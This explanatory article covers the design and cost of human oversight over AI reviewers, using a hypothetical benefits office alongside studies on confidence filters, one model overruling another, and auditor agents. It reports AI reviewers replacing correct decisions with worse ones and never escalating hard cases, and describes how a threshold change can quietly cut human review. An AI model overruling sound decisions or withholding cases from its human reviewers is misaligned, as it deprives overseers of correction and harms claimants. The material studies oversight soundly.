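The AI in this study is hypothetical. Chohlas-Wood assumed that it would flag 80% of the errors visible in a file and that 80% of its flags would be real. He also assumed that checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while an ordinary check of one part of a case takes ten minutes and succeeds 50% of the time. Part of the cost advantage therefore comes from these assumptions. At the benefits office, only 44% of flags are real, so a reviewer who spent five minutes on each would need about 11 minutes per real error, compared with just over six at the assumed 80%.

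The combination remained cheaper in most states when Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions one at a time. The result for AI flags alone varied much more, from 14 to all 27 places, depending on which kinds of error the AI could detect. The costs cover only reviewers' time, and the simulation doesn't measure wrongful refusals, which matter most to someone who needs the food.

The combination also creates a new blind spot, because reviewers who check a flagged case look only at the flag and don't search for other errors. This contributed to D.C.'s failure to reach the target. A caseworker at the benefits office who goes straight to the payslip the auditor flagged could likewise miss a mistake about the claimant's rent.

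### Confidence scores as a filter

An organisation can also use an AI's own confidence score to decide which cases people see. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) tested how much this depends on technical details. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sorted 1,200 questions to the UK prime minister into 21 policy topics under eight set-ups, which differed in their instructions or in how the model had to answer. Accuracy against human coders' labels ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3% across the set-ups.

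Yorke then applied a hypothetical rule that a person should review any answer with a score below 0.99. The rule sent between 0.9% and 41.0% of answers to a person, depending on the set-up. At the benefits office, that would be 90 to 4,100 claims a month.

The rule was useful in the standard set-up, where it flagged 36% of answers and the remaining ones were 83.6% accurate, compared with 69.6% for all answers. When the model had to write out its reasoning first, the rule flagged 0.9%, and accuracy among the rest hardly changed. The likely reason is that Yorke's software took the score from a selected point in the output, which could come before the final answer, so the score may not have measured confidence in that answer.

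A vendor could make a similar change in a routine update. The office's managers would see far fewer uncertain claims and might conclude that the adviser had improved. They should test the filter with seeded errors after each update and check a sample of the claims it lets through.

Sending people only the cases on which several set-ups disagree would miss the errors that all the set-ups share. All eight gave the same answer on 908 questions, but on 191 of these that answer differed from the human label. Some of the human labels may be debatable. For example, a question about a women's refuge in financial trouble could reasonably count as crime or as social welfare. But if the human labels are right, about a fifth of the unanimous answers were wrong and would never have reached a reviewer. The experiment covered one model and one task, and no people reviewed the answers.

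### When one AI may overrule another

So far the auditor has only flagged claims, but an office could save more time by letting it change recommendations itself. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) examines what happens when one AI model can overrule another.

In each task, the first model had to choose one of seven policies. The policy had to respect a limit that protected one person, and among those that did, the model had to choose the best for everyone. A second model reviewed the choice and recommended keeping or replacing it. Ali put the same recommendations through two rules:

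- Under *broad override*, the reviewer's recommendation always took effect if the software could read it.
- Under an *evidence gate*, it took effect only if the reviewer correctly showed that the original choice broke the limit and that the replacement didn't. A program checked this against the data.

Ali used two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Mistral Small. Under broad override, each reviewer replaced 85 of 96 correct choices with worse ones. The evidence gate left all 96 unchanged, as its design guarantees, but it didn't reduce the number of rule-breaking choices that ended up as the best policy.

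The gate's drawback is that it blocks improvements to choices that obey the rules but aren't the best. This hardly mattered on the policy tasks, because the reviewers rarely found the best option. They were much better at finding it in a second set of tasks, about choosing public projects. There, the gate blocked 49 successful improvements out of 96 for Qwen and 84 for Mistral.

Whether the gate is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the first decision is right. The benefits office's first decisions are right 96% of the time, which favours a gate. The auditor could reverse the refusal of claim B-20817 if a program confirmed that the employer's letter lists £240 of back pay and that the remaining £1,480 is under the limit. If the auditor merely thought a claimant deserved the benefit, a caseworker would have to decide.

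Ali also told the reviewers they could keep the original, replace it, or escalate the case if they couldn't verify the comparison. With these options, Qwen kept all 48 correct choices but also left 19 of 48 rule-breaking ones in place. Mistral replaced all 48 correct choices with worse ones. Neither model escalated any cases in 288 reviews. The tasks were artificial tables with seven options, and more capable models may behave differently, but an office shouldn't assume that an auditor will hand over hard cases just because its instructions allow it to.

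### Simple fixes for the auditor, hard ones for experts

*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) divides the work by difficulty. The project translates a US government reference library of mathematical functions into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the translated statement means the same as the original. An AI that drops a minus sign or adds a wrong assumption may still produce a provable statement.

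Each statement goes through three checks. Language models compare its meaning with the original, partly by translating it back into English. Where possible, a program calculates both sides of the formula at sample points. Another program looks for empty statements, such as those whose assumptions contradict each other, so that any conclusion follows.

When a statement fails the checks, an AI agent repairs simple faults, such as a wrong sign or a missing condition, and runs the checks again. It lists everything else for human review. Auditor agents then go through these lists, make any remaining simple fixes, and write an analysis of the issues that need an expert. Every statement they edit must pass the checks again. Only a human can approve a statement that fails, for example because the reference work has a misprint.

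If an agent introduces a new error while fixing another, and the new error passes all three checks, an expert may therefore never see it. Mei and Douglas made the checks strict to reduce this risk. On 471 statements from their own project, the checks accepted 105, of which five were wrong (4.8%). GPT-5.5 on its own accepted 178, of which 28 were wrong (15.7%). But the checks also flagged 45% of the correct statements, compared with 18% for GPT-5.5.

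Mei and Douglas find so many false alarms generally acceptable because auditor agents help to deal with them. The benefits office might not accept them. At the same rates, its auditor would catch about 393 of the 400 errors but also flag some 4,330 correct recommendations, so only 8% of its flags would mark real errors. In a mathematical library that others will build on, one wrong statement can do more harm than a long delay, but a claimant whose payment is delayed may not be able to pay the rent.

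The calculations also show how a different kind of checker can reduce shared errors. They flagged 41 statements that an outside collection of graduate-level problems listed as correct, and Mei and Douglas report that all 41 had defects. One was a false inequality that every AI judge in the comparison had accepted because the Lean version matched the original, which was itself wrong. The benefits office could likewise have an ordinary program recalculate every claimant's income, instead of asking a second language model whether the total looks right.

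### What oversight costs

According to McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, human oversight makes up 70–75% of the variable costs of running an AI agent that handles customer service at a bank, and payments for using the AI model make up another 20–25%. Variable costs rise with the number of cases, so these shares leave out fixed costs such as computing infrastructure and the staff who maintain the agent. McKinsey, which advises companies on such projects, doesn't explain how it calculated the shares. When a bank uses agents to sign up new customers, McKinsey expects risk and other specialists to review 10–20% of cases.

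If these figures are right, halving the amount of review would cut variable costs by 35% or more, while halving the price of the model would cut them by at most 12.5%. As models get cheaper, review makes up a larger share of the remaining costs, so managers have more reason to reduce it. McKinsey recommends redesigning the work so that fewer cases need a person and reviews are simpler. That can be an improvement, but managers can also send fewer cases to people just by changing a confidence threshold, which doesn't make any of the cases safer.

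At the benefits office, reviewing flags takes by far the least time per error prevented. It takes 143 hours and prevents a net 180 errors, or about 48 minutes per error. When caseworkers review everything without an auditor, preventing each error takes 208 hours.

Without the random sample, the office would learn about errors in the 9,140 unflagged claims mainly from appeals, which rarely reveal overpayments. Yet by the same measure, the sample is an obvious target for cuts, because it takes 50 hours a month and usually finds nothing. It fits Pan's argument about banks, that a human checkpoint may be necessary for audit or accountability even if it seldom changes anything. Pan also argues that a bank should be able to explain which risk each checkpoint controls.

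### Practice at GitHub and in financial audits

Security researchers at GitHub, which hosts software projects, use AI agents to search other people's code for vulnerabilities. They review only what the agents flag. In Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*, Peter Stöckli of GitHub says that a researcher validates every finding before the team sends it to a project's maintainers. The researcher confirms that the bug is real and serious enough to report, and includes a demonstration of it. The report usually comes from the researcher's own account, so maintainers know whom to ask.

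Stöckli believes this is one reason maintainers fix 95% of the problems the team reports. The figure is GitHub's own and doesn't account for vulnerabilities the agents missed. Misses matter less here than at a benefits office, because GitHub's search adds to a project's existing checks, so the project is no worse off if the agents overlook a bug. A benefits office that stops reading unflagged claims removes a check it used to have.

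GitHub also tries to deal with false alarms itself instead of passing them on to maintainers, many of whom already receive too many poor AI-generated reports. The benefits office should likewise check a flag before it asks a claimant for more documents.

Financial auditors, who check companies' accounts, have more freedom to choose how much human review to do. The *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* (2026), from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), lists human review as one of four ways to gain confidence in an AI tool's output. The others are system design, certification, and staff education and governance. Firms use professional judgement to decide how much of each to do.

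The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) treats the human reviewer as a possible source of error too. At certain points in an AI agent's work, a person may have to authorise an action or decide what happens next. The result may be deficient if that person doesn't understand the task, lacks technical knowledge or is prone to automation bias. An auditor may also misunderstand a correct output. If a tool looks for leases in a set of contracts and summarises only those parts, the auditor may think it has summarised the whole contracts.

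According to the FRC's *AI in audit* (2025), a firm may be able to document less about a research tool if its staff check all of the tool's outputs against the cited sources.

ITPro's *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme*, based on a Financial Times report, describes a KPMG trial in which 100 AI agents reviewed a large company's accounts while a human team did its own audit. KPMG's UK head of audit said the agents went deeper and sometimes asked better questions. But people had to instruct them, supply data, check their work and sign off the results, and an accountant had to step in when an agent failed on a regulatory point. KPMG plans to extend the trial to 20 more companies. Running two audits in parallel is expensive, but it would let the firm count the problems each side found that the other missed. The firm needs that information before it can safely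 reduce either side's work.
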